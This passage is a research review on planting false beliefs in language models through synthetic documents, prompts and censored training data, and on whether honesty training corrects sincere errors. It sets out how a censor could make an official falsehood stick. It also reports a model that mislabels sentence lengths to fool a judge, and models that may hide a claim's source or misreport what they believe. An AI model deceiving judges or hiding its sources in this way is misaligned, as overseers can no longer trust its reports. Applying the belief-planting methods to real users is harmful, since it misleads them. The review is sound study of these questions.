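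Overall, the warning only slightly reduced the trained models' belief in the falsehoods, and the models usually held their position in debate. The debate may have been a fairly easy test, though. In the published Kansas transcript, the opponent argues that a win that narrow could not have had such large effects, but never tells the model that the amendment failed.

Stronger evidence had more effect. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth, the trained models often gave up the false claim. But the original model also moved strongly towards the falsehood when the search results supported it. The trained models therefore seem to have been deferring to the search results, and the change does not show that they had known the truth all along.

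Longer reasoning made almost no difference. The researchers planted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. Some prompts asked for 30 steps of reasoning or told the model to think as if for a full working day. It abandoned the planted fact partway through in at most about 10% of cases. On cakes, it wrote that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. The researchers suspect that training for reasoning gives models little practice in questioning their own beliefs. Future training could change this, and 1,200 tokens is not much reasoning by the standards of late 2026.

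To check whether the trained models were pretending, the researchers told an untrained model to pretend that a false claim was true. It did well on simple questions but tended to drop the claim when told to scrutinise its answers. When a wrong answer would harm someone, it also dropped the subtle claims and the false recent events much more often than the trained models did. This is some of the best evidence that the trained models were making sincere errors.

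### Looking inside the model

The researchers also looked for belief in the models' internal activity. They trained a probe on 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects, then applied it to pairs such as "cakes bake at 350°F" and "cakes bake at 450°F". For most planted falsehoods, though not the most egregious ones, the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

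However, the probe gave similar results for the prompted models, which abandoned the same claims under pressure. An ordinary truth probe alone evidently cannot establish what a model believes.

A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used synthetic documents to plant 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not planted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each. Because some of the planted facts were true, the probe could not succeed merely by detecting which facts had been planted.

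This probe caught most of the falsehoods, but it missed all the false events set after the model's knowledge ended and three of the five recent ones. It could not distinguish those falsehoods from real knowledge.

A model might still believe a falsehood that the probe detected. The synthetic documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe seems to have relied partly on whether a statement seemed normal or unexpected, though a model can believe a surprising statement.

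The tests also don't prove that training erased the older knowledge. In a more demanding experiment, researchers would plant 20 falsehoods in a model, retrain it on the truth about ten of them, and see whether it recovered the truth about the other ten. If it did, it must have kept those facts all along.

### Agreement and credibility

Slocum and colleagues tested what made the documents persuasive by starting with a flawed set and having Claude correct one kind of fault at a time. The original documents contradicted the planned story in places, stated the claim vaguely, and contained giveaways such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents agree with the story and state it directly increased the model's belief substantially. Making them look realistic mattered much less.

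The models learned the claims about equally well whether the researchers attributed them to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

The researchers added a line to the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. This warning reduced belief only in the egregious falsehoods, even though the models easily recognised that such documents were false when asked directly whether they were trustworthy.

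These results make more sense given that this training rewards the model only for predicting text. If every document gives 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes, storing that number helps the model predict all of them, whoever wrote them. Knowing that one author is a famous chef and another is a fraud would help only if they gave different temperatures. In these documents they never did, so the experiment does not show whether credibility would matter if sources disagreed. Earlier research that Slocum and colleagues cite suggests that models can learn to favour sources that look reliable.

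One intervention did stop the models from learning the falsehoods. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which the instructions called the claim false and told the assistant to pretend it was true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer stated the claim. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not what its usual character believes. If so, the distinction between an assistant's own views and those it voices in a role has a practical basis.

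The variety of the documents also mattered. For direct questions, training on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents, but it worked much worse when the model had to apply the fact elsewhere. This may limit the influence of some propaganda. If a hundred newspapers reprint one agency report, a model might learn to recite the official death toll, but it would probably learn to reason from that figure only if engineering reports, school lessons and memoirs also relied on it.

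### Why blatant falsehoods stayed brittle

The results varied a good deal by grade.

| Test after training on the documents | Later and recent events | Subtle claims | Egregious claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in practical tasks | Usually | Usually | Less often |
| Overlooks the claim when looking for errors | Usually | Usually | Often not |
| Still learns the claim if each document carries a warning | Yes | Yes | Less well |
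| Ordinary probe reads the claim as true | Usually | Usually | Not the most extreme claims |
| Stricter probe fails to catch the claim | All later events and three of five recent ones | No | No |

The model that learned a false law of gravity was especially inconsistent. Its training text stated that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

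The likely reason is that basic facts are connected to many others. A model's training data includes the true law of gravity in discussions of orbits and tides and in many worked problems. Forty thousand documents can teach the model a new formula without changing everything that depends on the old one, so an indirect question can still bring out the truth. Training can probably instill a false result for a vote in Kansas more easily, because few other facts depend on it.

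Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which falsehoods the model would come to believe. Before training, they had the model choose between the true and false answers and measured how much probability it gave the false one. That probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most of their tests. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility was less informative.

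Belief in the more plausible claims typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Belief in the egregious claims kept increasing with more documents, but these had to be new rather than repeated. One false claim, about a supposed convention among programmers, appeared in about 80% of answers after training on 40,000 different documents, compared with 50% after training on 2,000 documents repeated many times.

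Across models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones believed the planted facts at least as strongly as the smaller ones.

### False facts that appear only in the prompt

A government or developer could also put the official account in a chatbot's hidden instructions without changing its training. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, November 2026) examined how models, mainly Qwen3-8B, handle false statements they receive this way.

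The unmodified model sometimes went along with the statement, but it almost always mentioned that the information came from the prompt. On simple questions, 9% of its answers treated the claim as the model's own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on synthetic documents about many false facts. Each document began with a labelled field stating its false fact. The model treated new false statements in that field as its own knowledge 65% of the time after training on 100 facts, and 86% of the time after 10,000.

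They also used a tool called a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle of a model into words the model is inclined to produce. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" in the lens's output. These words were common when the unmodified model processed a false statement from the prompt, which suggests that it recognised the falsehood. They were rare in the specially trained model and in models trained on documents about that one fact.

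This seems to conflict with the results of Slocum and colleagues, whose probe classified prompted falsehoods as true. The experiments used different models and instruments, and Slocum and colleagues used a long, persuasive prompt, while Sutradhar and Roger used a bare statement. Both teams found that prompted claims were weaker when challenged. When a user insisted that reliable sources contradicted the claim, even the specially trained model backed down more often than one trained on documents about a single fact.

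Sutradhar and Roger tried to close the remaining gap by rewarding the model for never mentioning the prompt. The model then mentioned it less often, but they warn that it may only have learned to hide where the claim came from. Any training that rewards an outward sign of belief carries the same risk.

An ordinary chatbot with the official death toll in its hidden instructions is probably closer to the unmodified model. If it has learned that 400 people died and answers 40 because of the instructions, it is misreporting. If it has never learned a death toll, it has no other figure to compare with the official one and may accept it.

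### From planted facts to official accounts

Many official falsehoods are of the more plausible kind. A lowered death toll or an altered vote count contradicts particular reports but little else that a model has learned. The false account of the Kansas vote similarly changes one result and gives a believable explanation for it. Denying that a famous and heavily photographed event happened is less plausible, and is more like claiming that the Berlin Wall was fake.

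Slocum and colleagues had to overwrite what a finished model already knew, such as Llama's knowledge that cakes bake at 350°F. A state that curates pretraining text may prevent a model from learning the true account at all, which would probably make the false belief deeper. The closest comparison in their experiments is false claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model had no true account of these events to overwrite, and even the stricter probe could not distinguish the false claims from the model's real knowledge.

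That comparison is imperfect. The researchers chose surprising real events, so the false versions, in which the events often did not happen, seemed likely from the start. Even so, a claim is egregious to a model only if it conflicts with what the model has learned. To a model that had read nothing else about Berlin, the story of the fake wall might not seem strange.

Other differences make the experiments more likely than most propaganda to instill a false belief. The synthetic documents made up half of the training text, came last in training, and almost never contradicted one another. Official reports about one dam would be a tiny part of a pretraining corpus and might appear alongside survivors' accounts. A real disaster also leaves traces that censors may miss, such as a hospital's budget or a sudden fall in school enrolment, and a model might connect them.

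Finetuning a model on planted facts also leaves traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that an AI investigator could often identify the subject of such training by comparing the model's internal activity before and after finetuning, even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. Official accounts in a pretraining corpus would probably be harder for an auditor to detect than facts planted by finetuning, because they are mixed with other text from the beginning and there is usually no earlier version of the model to compare.

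A model is most likely to form a deep false belief when many kinds of text rely on the official account and the true one is almost absent. If the training data contains both accounts, they compete as the model learns. Experiments on models that are already trained cannot reproduce that competition, so researchers have also trained small models from scratch on contradictory text.

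## When does a false account survive training, and when does the truth get through?

Training text from a controlled press may contain both the true account of an event and a false official one, or only the official one. Experiments on small models suggest that when both are present, the true account has a modest advantage if the false versions contradict one another, but usually none if they agree. When a censor has removed the true account, a model can still learn it from documents the filter missed, and may infer some of it from other facts, though less reliably.

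### When the training text contains both accounts

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on text containing 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. In one version of the text, the mistakes were random. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

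As a rough parallel, suppose a model reads two death tolls for each of several thousand disasters, one true and one false. If the false figures come from rumours, some will be too high and others too low, with no pattern. If they come from a government that always announces a tenth of the real toll, they follow a rule, so 400 deaths become 40. The government's figures are a coherent falsehood, meaning a false account whose parts agree with each other.

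A language model gives every possible continuation a probability. For each problem, Krestnikov listed all the wrong solutions that the error-making program could have produced, 12 on average, and calculated the correct solution's share of the total:

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + … + P(falseₙ)]

A share of 50% is neutral because each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced those frequencies would give half the probability to the correct solution and half to the wrong ones combined.

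Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with one wrong answer, which makes models look more truthful than they are. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a 50% probability and cannot predict which of 12 mistakes to expect. It divides the other 50% among the mistakes, giving each about 4%. The correct solution then beats any single mistake, even though the model gives the mistakes together the same probability as the truth. On a comparison of this kind, Krestnikov's model with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) favoured the correct solution 87.4% of the time.

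On the fairer measure, the correct solution received 59.0% of the probability against random errors and 48.8% against the single false rule. The second figure was 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, since shorter text tends to receive more probability. So the model gave somewhat more probability to the truth than to random errors, but no more than to a consistent falsehood.

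Larger models gave much the same results on problems they had not seen in training.

| Wrong solutions in the training text | 418 million parameters | 1.12 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| Random errors | 56.8% | 55.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Varied errors that follow a pattern | 44.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |

In the last row, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of about ten forms the wrong answer took. A government would be doing something similar if it announced a tenth of the real toll for floods and a fifth for fires. The correct share fell below 50%, but in a 474-million-parameter model the correct solution still had almost twice the probability of the particular wrong one that the pattern called for, so the drop does not mean that the models came to prefer the falsehood. Krestnikov could not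 tell whether they had moved towards the false system or had only become less sure of the right answer.

When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. Comparing pairs is fair here because each problem has only one false answer. Random errors had to be far more common to have the same effect. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, the models still gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% they would have given it by copying frequencies.

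Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose, with 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and copies in which every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on both versions preferred the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they showed no sign of favouring the real geography.

### How far these results reach

In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov attributed models' preference for truth to compression. One rule that produces all the right answers takes less room to store than thousands of unrelated mistakes, so a model with limited room might favour it. If so, models should resist complicated false rules more strongly than simple ones. Krestnikov tested false rules that required a model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants, and the share of correct answers did not rise with complexity. Krestnikov withdrew the claim in the November 2026 version. The outcome seems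 to depend on whether the model can predict the false answer from the question.

The simplest of those rules, which added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct, is an exception to the main finding. The correct solution held 55.6% against it, although the rule was perfectly consistent. Krestnikov has not tested an explanation for this. Perhaps the correct steps around the mistake made the model less likely to favor it, as a true detail in an official report can undermine the rest.

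These models are tiny by current standards and were trained only on school mathematics. The 59.0% result also did not hold for smaller models. On the same text, those with 26 million parameters or fewer showed no preference for the truth, partly because they spread probability over answers that had never appeared. The finding suggests that predicting text does not by itself push a model towards the truth, but it can't be used to estimate how often a commercial model would accept an official lie.

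In real training data, a disputed claim is also connected to many undisputed ones. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, show how much those connections can help. They trained models on chess games that contained no checks, which are attacks on the king. When a check occurred in a new game, these models ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on complete games. The models evidently learned most of what makes a good reply to check from the rest of chess.

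They then taught models that had never been trained on replies to check either the real rule or a scrambled one, which swapped the moves around in the same way every time. The two rules were equally hard for a new model to learn, but a model that already knew the rest of chess needed between 2.4 and 16 times as much text to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. The scrambled rule was just as consistent, but the real one fit better with everything else the model had learned.

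Marosi and Antal taught the two rules separately, so their experiment does not show which one a model would learn if both appeared in the same text. Scrambled chess moves are also much less plausible than a cover story. Still, the experiment suggests a limit to Krestnikov's result. A consistent falsehood is most likely to survive training when little else in the training text bears on it, as with a lowered death toll.

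Models may also learn which sources to trust. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models absorbed more from sources that the rest of the training data confirmed than from sources it contradicted. An official newspaper that lies about the dam could still benefit from this. Its accurate football scores, train timetables and weather reports would give it a better record than an anonymous blog that has only the survivors' stories.

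### Models trained on text from before a chosen date

Vintage language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, are the cleanest available test of what happens when the true account is missing. Their developers have the same practical problem as a censor, keeping a known set of facts out of a vast collection of text, though they don't want to deceive anyone. Leaks are easy to recognise because a model with a 1930 cutoff should contain no information about 1940.

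The largest well-documented model of this kind is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Besides relying on publication dates, they built a program to detect and remove documents with wording typical of later years.

The filter did not remove everything it was meant to. An early version of the model, with 7 billion parameters, correctly identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed three New Deal laws, though it dated two of them wrongly. The final version, with 13 billion parameters, can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

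Later knowledge can reach a model trained on old texts in several ways. A catalogue may give the wrong date for a modern book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction or footnotes to an old one. Levine and colleagues also found that recent AI systems for transcribing scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts. Post-training can introduce modern influences too. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, after which the 7-billion-parameter version tended to answer in the style of a web list.

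In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to be stricter. They trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. To keep modern ideas out of post-training, they built the model's sample answers from words in the historical documents, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

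TypewriterLM still gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, and an early version described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to serials, which libraries often date by their first issue. The catalogue dated a series on American mineral resources to 1882 and the journal of the House of Representatives to 1789, so volumes published decades after 1913 passed the filter.

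To see how common such leaks were, Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events. The post-trained talkie showed some real knowledge of 53.3% of the events before its cutoff date and 0.9% of those after it. The two post-trained versions of TypewriterLM scored just over 20% on earlier events and no more than 0.6% on later ones. Both filters therefore worked well overall. But the models failed to recall many events that their training text probably described, so a wrong answer about a later event is only weak evidence that no document mentioned it. Luo and colleagues note that a model may also have picked up later social values, which are much harder to detect than a later date.

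Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, faced a harder version of the problem, because collections of old Chinese books seldom record when a book was written. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty its opening lines seemed to mention, which placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus contained little from after 1644 except some scattered modern material. When Liu gave the model the names of the Qing reigns up to the one current in 1840, it continued with the next reign, which began in 1851.

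For the second attempt, Liu had a Claude model use each book's title, catalogue entry and opening lines to judge whether it predated 1840. Liu also deleted paragraphs that contained later names. The new model, Lüshi-1840, no longer named the next reign. Liu then searched the cleaned text for signs of later writing that the filter had not used, and found at least four whole books that may be too late, prefaces from the 1840s, and 2,741 notes by the 1924 editor of a medical classic.

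None of Liu's tests on the model itself revealed this leftover material. A censor who questions a finished model and gets only the official account likewise cannot conclude that the training text was clean.

The filter also removed more than Liu intended. Lüshi-1840 contains little information about events after about 1820, because the court did not compile its chronicle of 1821 to 1850 until 1856. Most writing about an event appears after it happens, so a censor who bans everything published in a troublesome decade would also lose that decade's accounts of earlier, harmless events.

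### What these models say about the world

Such models can be well informed about their own period. Liu asked Lüshi-1840 to pick people's courtesy names, the second names that educated Chinese people took as adults, from four options. It was right for 82.4% of people who had died before 1800, compared with 73.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, a general model about seven times its size. For people born in 1840 or later, it scored 34.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.3%.

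They also describe their period as though it were the present. When Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM what a train was, it described carriages behind a locomotive that travelled at twenty to forty miles an hour. It described a coach as a covered vehicle with two horses. The answer about trains describes a modern railway poorly but fairly reflects what the model had read, as one would expect from an honest model with outdated sources. However, Luo and colleagues did not challenge the model on these answers, and they caution that a different prompt could bring out a different meaning of the same word.

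The models tend to make up answers about things outside their period. Liu prompted both versions of the Chinese model with "fire-wheel carriage", a mid-nineteenth-century term for a train. The contaminated version's answer was that people now called it a train. Lüshi-1840's answer was that the carriage got its name from the force of fire, a reasonable guess from the characters alone. The Victorian model described in *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) called a computer a "hypertrophied lung".

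*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour in another model of classical Chinese. The model explained the internet in the language of Qing officials discussing manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade. When asked whether a cat could be emperor, it said yes and then discussed filial piety.

These inventions are false, but they are hardly sincere errors, because a model that has never read about Bitcoin probably has no settled view of it and would answer differently if the question were reworded. So deleting the true account is not enough to give a model a particular false belief. A censor who wants it to answer 40 consistently also has to put that figure in the training data.

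### Working out a missing fact

Even a perfect filter leaves related facts behind. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could combine them. They gave five cities code names and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to predict the distance and direction from each one to other cities identified by name. One training example put "City 50337" 16,900 km from Sydney. No example named the hidden city or mentioned its country, language or food, and all the named cities were at least 2,000 km from it.

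In principle, three distances are enough to locate the hidden city. The first places it on a circle around Sydney. A second circle, around another known city, crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which point is right. But the model saw the distances only one at a time during training, and it then had to answer without any of them in its prompt and without reasoning in writing.

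After 25,225 examples, about 5,000 for each city, the model gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred. When it had to choose the typical food of City 50337, which was Paris, from a list that included dishes of neighbouring countries, it gave the right dish an average probability of 57%.

This shows that a model can learn a fact even after every statement of it is deleted from the training data. Another of their experiments may be closer to the case of a death toll, because the model had to estimate a quantity. They trained models on individual tosses of biased coins, then asked how often each coin landed heads. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The models' answers were often wrong, but they leaned in the right direction. From the probabilities alone, the researchers could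 tell which coin a GPT-3.5 model had seen in 22 of 24 cases.

Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable. It varied between training runs and with the wording of questions, and it was weak when the hidden structure was complicated. They built datasets that contained thousands of relevant examples and little else. In ordinary pretraining, the clues would be rarer and scattered among billions of unrelated documents, though the greater variety of the text might help.

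Later research has found more kinds of inference that models can make from training data, but has not shown that they make them reliably. *Out-of-Context Abduction* cites work in which models correctly described a behaviour that they had been trained to show but had never read about. Marosi and Antal found narrower learning in chess. Practice at answering knight checks, which a player cannot block, did not improve a small model's play in positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

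GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in the experiments of Treutlein and colleagues. Both are now several generations old, and current models can probably connect more of the clues, but even a perfect reasoner needs clues. Paris is a famous city, and the model already knew its location, country and food, so it only had to match the code name to something familiar. To find the death toll from a little-known dam, the model would have to reconstruct the number from burial records, pension payments or whatever else the censor had overlooked.

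### Removing one subject from the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the removal of a single subject, which is more relevant to censorship because a censor rarely wants to remove everything after a certain date. They wanted to produce models that could not help anyone make a biological weapon, so they filtered out text on the relevant biology and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest.

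The researchers first had a language model list key terms from scientific papers on the subject. Their stronger filter discarded any document containing two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The method was crude, and they chose to remove too much rather than too little.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions they had to answer without a list of options. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no clear loss. Even after the researchers trained them on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, the filtered models remained much less knowledgeable about it than the unfiltered one.

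However, the models could still use the missing information when someone gave it to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. The models had lost particular facts but could still read and reason about biology. Similarly, a model that had never encountered the figure of 400 could presumably summarise a survivor's account well if a user pasted it into the conversation.

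O'Brien and colleagues also tried to instill false beliefs, not just ignorance, by adding false documents about the subject. These made little difference, and sometimes the models' test scores went up. The researchers suspect that the documents failed to create coherent false beliefs because they had altered each one separately, without a common story. This fits what Slocum and colleagues found about consistency in synthetic documents, although the multiple-choice tests may also have given misleading results by rewarding good guesses.

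O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents than for general tendencies that a model can pick up almost anywhere. They compared their results with attempts to remove toxic and harmful text, which had not reliably made models better behaved. If they are right, a government could remove the details of a massacre more easily than sympathy for protesters.

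Single facts can be hard to remove. *Under the Influence* (2026) compared models trained on full collections of text with models trained on the same text without the passages that supported certain facts. The full model learned only 52 facts that the filtered model did not when the text came from the web, and 261 when it came from Wikipedia. The models were weak, so they had few facts to lose, and the test was multiple choice. In one case, removing mentions of Warsaw helped the model stop confusing it with Prague and correctly name the Czech capital.

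Researchers disagree about how long the ignorance would last if the missing text came back. Marosi and Antal found that models that lacked a skill could learn it from a small fraction of the text a new model would need, and that the fraction shrank as the models improved in other ways. They also cite an experiment by Rathi and Radford in which retraining undid the removal of a medical subject with less than 0.2% as much text as the original pretraining used. That may not conflict with the resistance O'Brien and colleagues observed, since the 300 million tokens they used were equal to only about 0.06% of the pretraining text.

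### What a censor would need

A censor would first need a consistent official account. If one newspaper reports 40 deaths, another 65 and a third none, the errors are scattered, and on Krestnikov's evidence the true figure has an advantage. The censor can avoid this problem by issuing central instructions to the press. False tolls would be even harder for a model to reject if the censor lowered every toll by a fixed formula instead of improvising each figure.

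Consistency also makes leaks less damaging. The text used to train talkie presumably named no other president for 1936, so nothing contradicted the few stray documents about Roosevelt. Reports of 400 deaths, by contrast, would have to compete with every document that gave 40. In Krestnikov's experiment, the true solution appeared in one case out of five, and the models still usually preferred the false one. A censor may therefore not need to remove every true report if the official reports greatly outnumber the true ones and little else in the training text contradicts the official account.

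Wide coverage is harder to achieve. The official account would have to dominate every language and type of source that the developer collects, and a government has little power over foreign newspapers. Even China's data standards allow developers to use foreign text within limits. The government's own denials would also leak some information. An article that condemns the "rumour" of 400 deaths puts that number into the training text, and a keyword filter that removed the article would also remove the official denial.

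How much general knowledge a model loses depends on how much other text is removed along with the unwanted text. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly a tenth of their documents without a measurable loss elsewhere, because a single subject occupies only a small part of the web and they replaced what they removed with other text. Removing whole periods causes a much larger loss. Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation as talkie, but on modern web text, and it did better on tests of knowledge. About half the gap disappeared when they left out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. They attribute the rest to errors in the scanned text and a different mix of subjects.

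On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, the post-trained talkie scored 22.6%, while two leading models of 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3, scored 98.2% and 94.4%. Most of that difference probably comes from the leading models' greater size and more advanced training, since Qwen2.5 7B, an older model trained on modern text, scored only 25.5%. A government that wanted a competitive model could remove a few events from the training text, but not most of what foreigners have written, because those sources also contain much of the world's science, engineering and ordinary news.

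## What does honesty training do to a model that is sincerely mistaken?

Casademunt and colleagues used honesty training to bring out facts that two Qwen models had learned but often withheld. If a model has learned only the official death toll, honesty training has no other figure to bring out. The argument that honesty training won't correct such a model has four steps.

1. Honesty training rewards a model when its statements match its beliefs.
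2. A sincerely mistaken model already states what it believes.
3. It therefore earns the reward for its false answer, and the training gives it no reason to change that answer.
4. If the training has any effect, it may be to make the model give the false answer more firmly.

If a model wrongly believes that 40 people died, better honesty training would make it say so more reliably without correcting the belief.

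*Representation Engineering* (2023) calls sincere errors "capability failures", but that label is slightly misleading when the model learned its training data well and the errors came from an unreliable press.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A developer asks a model many questions on which the official account is false. Let *k* be the share of questions on which the model holds the true belief, and *h* the chance that it reports a true belief when it has one. Otherwise it gives the official account. Then

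share of true answers = *h* × *k*

Suppose honesty training works perfectly and raises *h* from 0.4 to 1. The table shows the effect on a model that has learned most of the truth and on one that has learned little of it.

| | *k* = 0.9 | *k* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| True answers before training | 36% | 8% |
| True answers after training | 90% | 20% |
| Misreporting before training | 54% | 12% |
| Sincere errors, before and after | 10% | 80% |
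| Answers that match the model's belief, before training | 46% | 88% |

Honesty training multiplies the share of true answers by 2.5 for both models, but this raises it from 36% to 90% for one and only from 8% to 20% for the other. The share cannot exceed *k*, the fraction of questions on which the model's belief is true, because honesty training can remove misreporting but not sincere errors.

The last row poses the biggest problem for an auditor. Before training, the model that believes most of the official falsehoods looks much more honest than the better-informed one, because it usually says what it believes. An auditor who read only the honesty score on Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark, and not the accuracy score, would pick the wrong model.

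In the formula, *h* and *k* are fixed and separate, but in real training they may not be. Honesty training could raise *k* if its examples contained the missing facts, or lower it if they contained official falsehoods.

### Where the argument could fail

Developers cannot directly reward a model for saying what it believes, because they cannot simply read off its beliefs. They have to reward something else, such as answers that a judge considers true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effects of doing this. It defines an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable given what it has observed.

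Their example is a football referee who relies on the linesmen to judge whether a player was offside. If infallible video replays later decide whether the referee earns a bonus, the best policy is to make the call that seems most likely to be right. Rewarding truth therefore encourages honesty, even in a referee who is sometimes wrong. Unlike a reward for sincerity, it also penalises sincere errors. If a developer knows that 400 people died and marks an answer of 40 as wrong, training pushes the model towards the correct figure. The argument then fails at its first step, but only because the developer has taught the model a fact.

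The result is worse if the judge is mistaken too. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the judge makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable model will end up giving the answers the judge believes, not the ones it believes itself. Random mistakes do less damage because a model can't anticipate them. But judges who learned history from the same newspapers will make the same mistakes every time. If a model had learned the true toll of 400, such judges would train it to say 40, so a programme intended to raise *h* would lower it. The proof assumes an ideally capable model, and real training is messier, but it seems clear that training would push models in this direction.

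Another possible weakness is that training on one subject can change answers on others. A model trained to admit mistakes might become more doubtful in general, or pick up the outlook of whoever wrote the training examples. Casademunt and colleagues could not rule this out for Qwen. Either change could disturb a false belief but would not reliably replace it with a true one.

Whether honesty training makes a false belief firmer depends on the method. If a developer trains a model to reproduce its own sincere answers, each example makes those answers slightly more probable, so a model that used to say 40 nine times out of ten may come to say it every time. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the scores its answers receive, usually by comparing several answers to the same question. If it answers 40 every time and always earns full marks, it learns nothing from the comparison. Direct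 measurements of this effect on beliefs that came from a controlled press are hard to find, so the fourth step is the least certain.

### Confessions and self-reports

In the best-known recent form of honesty training, a model learns to report on its own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions and aims the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating never lowers the main answer's score.

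In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled a weak judge. It then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might work even when the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the judge. Cheating then earns more reward on average than trying to solve the task. When asked to confess, the model could try to trick the judge again, with the same 50% chance of success. But it could also show how it cheated, which is easy to do and easy to check. If that convinces the judge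 more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than lying.

This reasoning applies to a model that knows it has cheated. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions occurred when the model was genuinely confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't noticed its mistake. Barak and colleagues likewise report that models fail to confess honestly more often when they were confused than when they misbehaved intentionally.

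A model that sincerely gives a false official death toll cannot notice its mistake. In its confession, it would presumably list accuracy among its aims and report that it had met them. The judge might not object, because the method doesn't require correct answers to compare against. This has the great practical advantage of letting developers use confessions on tasks where nobody knows the right answer, but it also means that the procedure may leave the model's mistake unchallenged.

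The list of uncertainties is a little more likely to help, because a model that has read a few conflicting reports might mention them there. But Barak and colleagues warn that a model may confess honestly about what developers ask and still leave out problems the developers did not know to ask about.

Other methods separate the reporting further from the assistant. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest reviewer in a removable set of extra weights, which developers switch off while the main model answers. This lets them train the reviewer to flag answers as readily as they like without affecting ordinary use. But the reviewer runs on the same underlying model, so it would probably mark the same death toll as correct.

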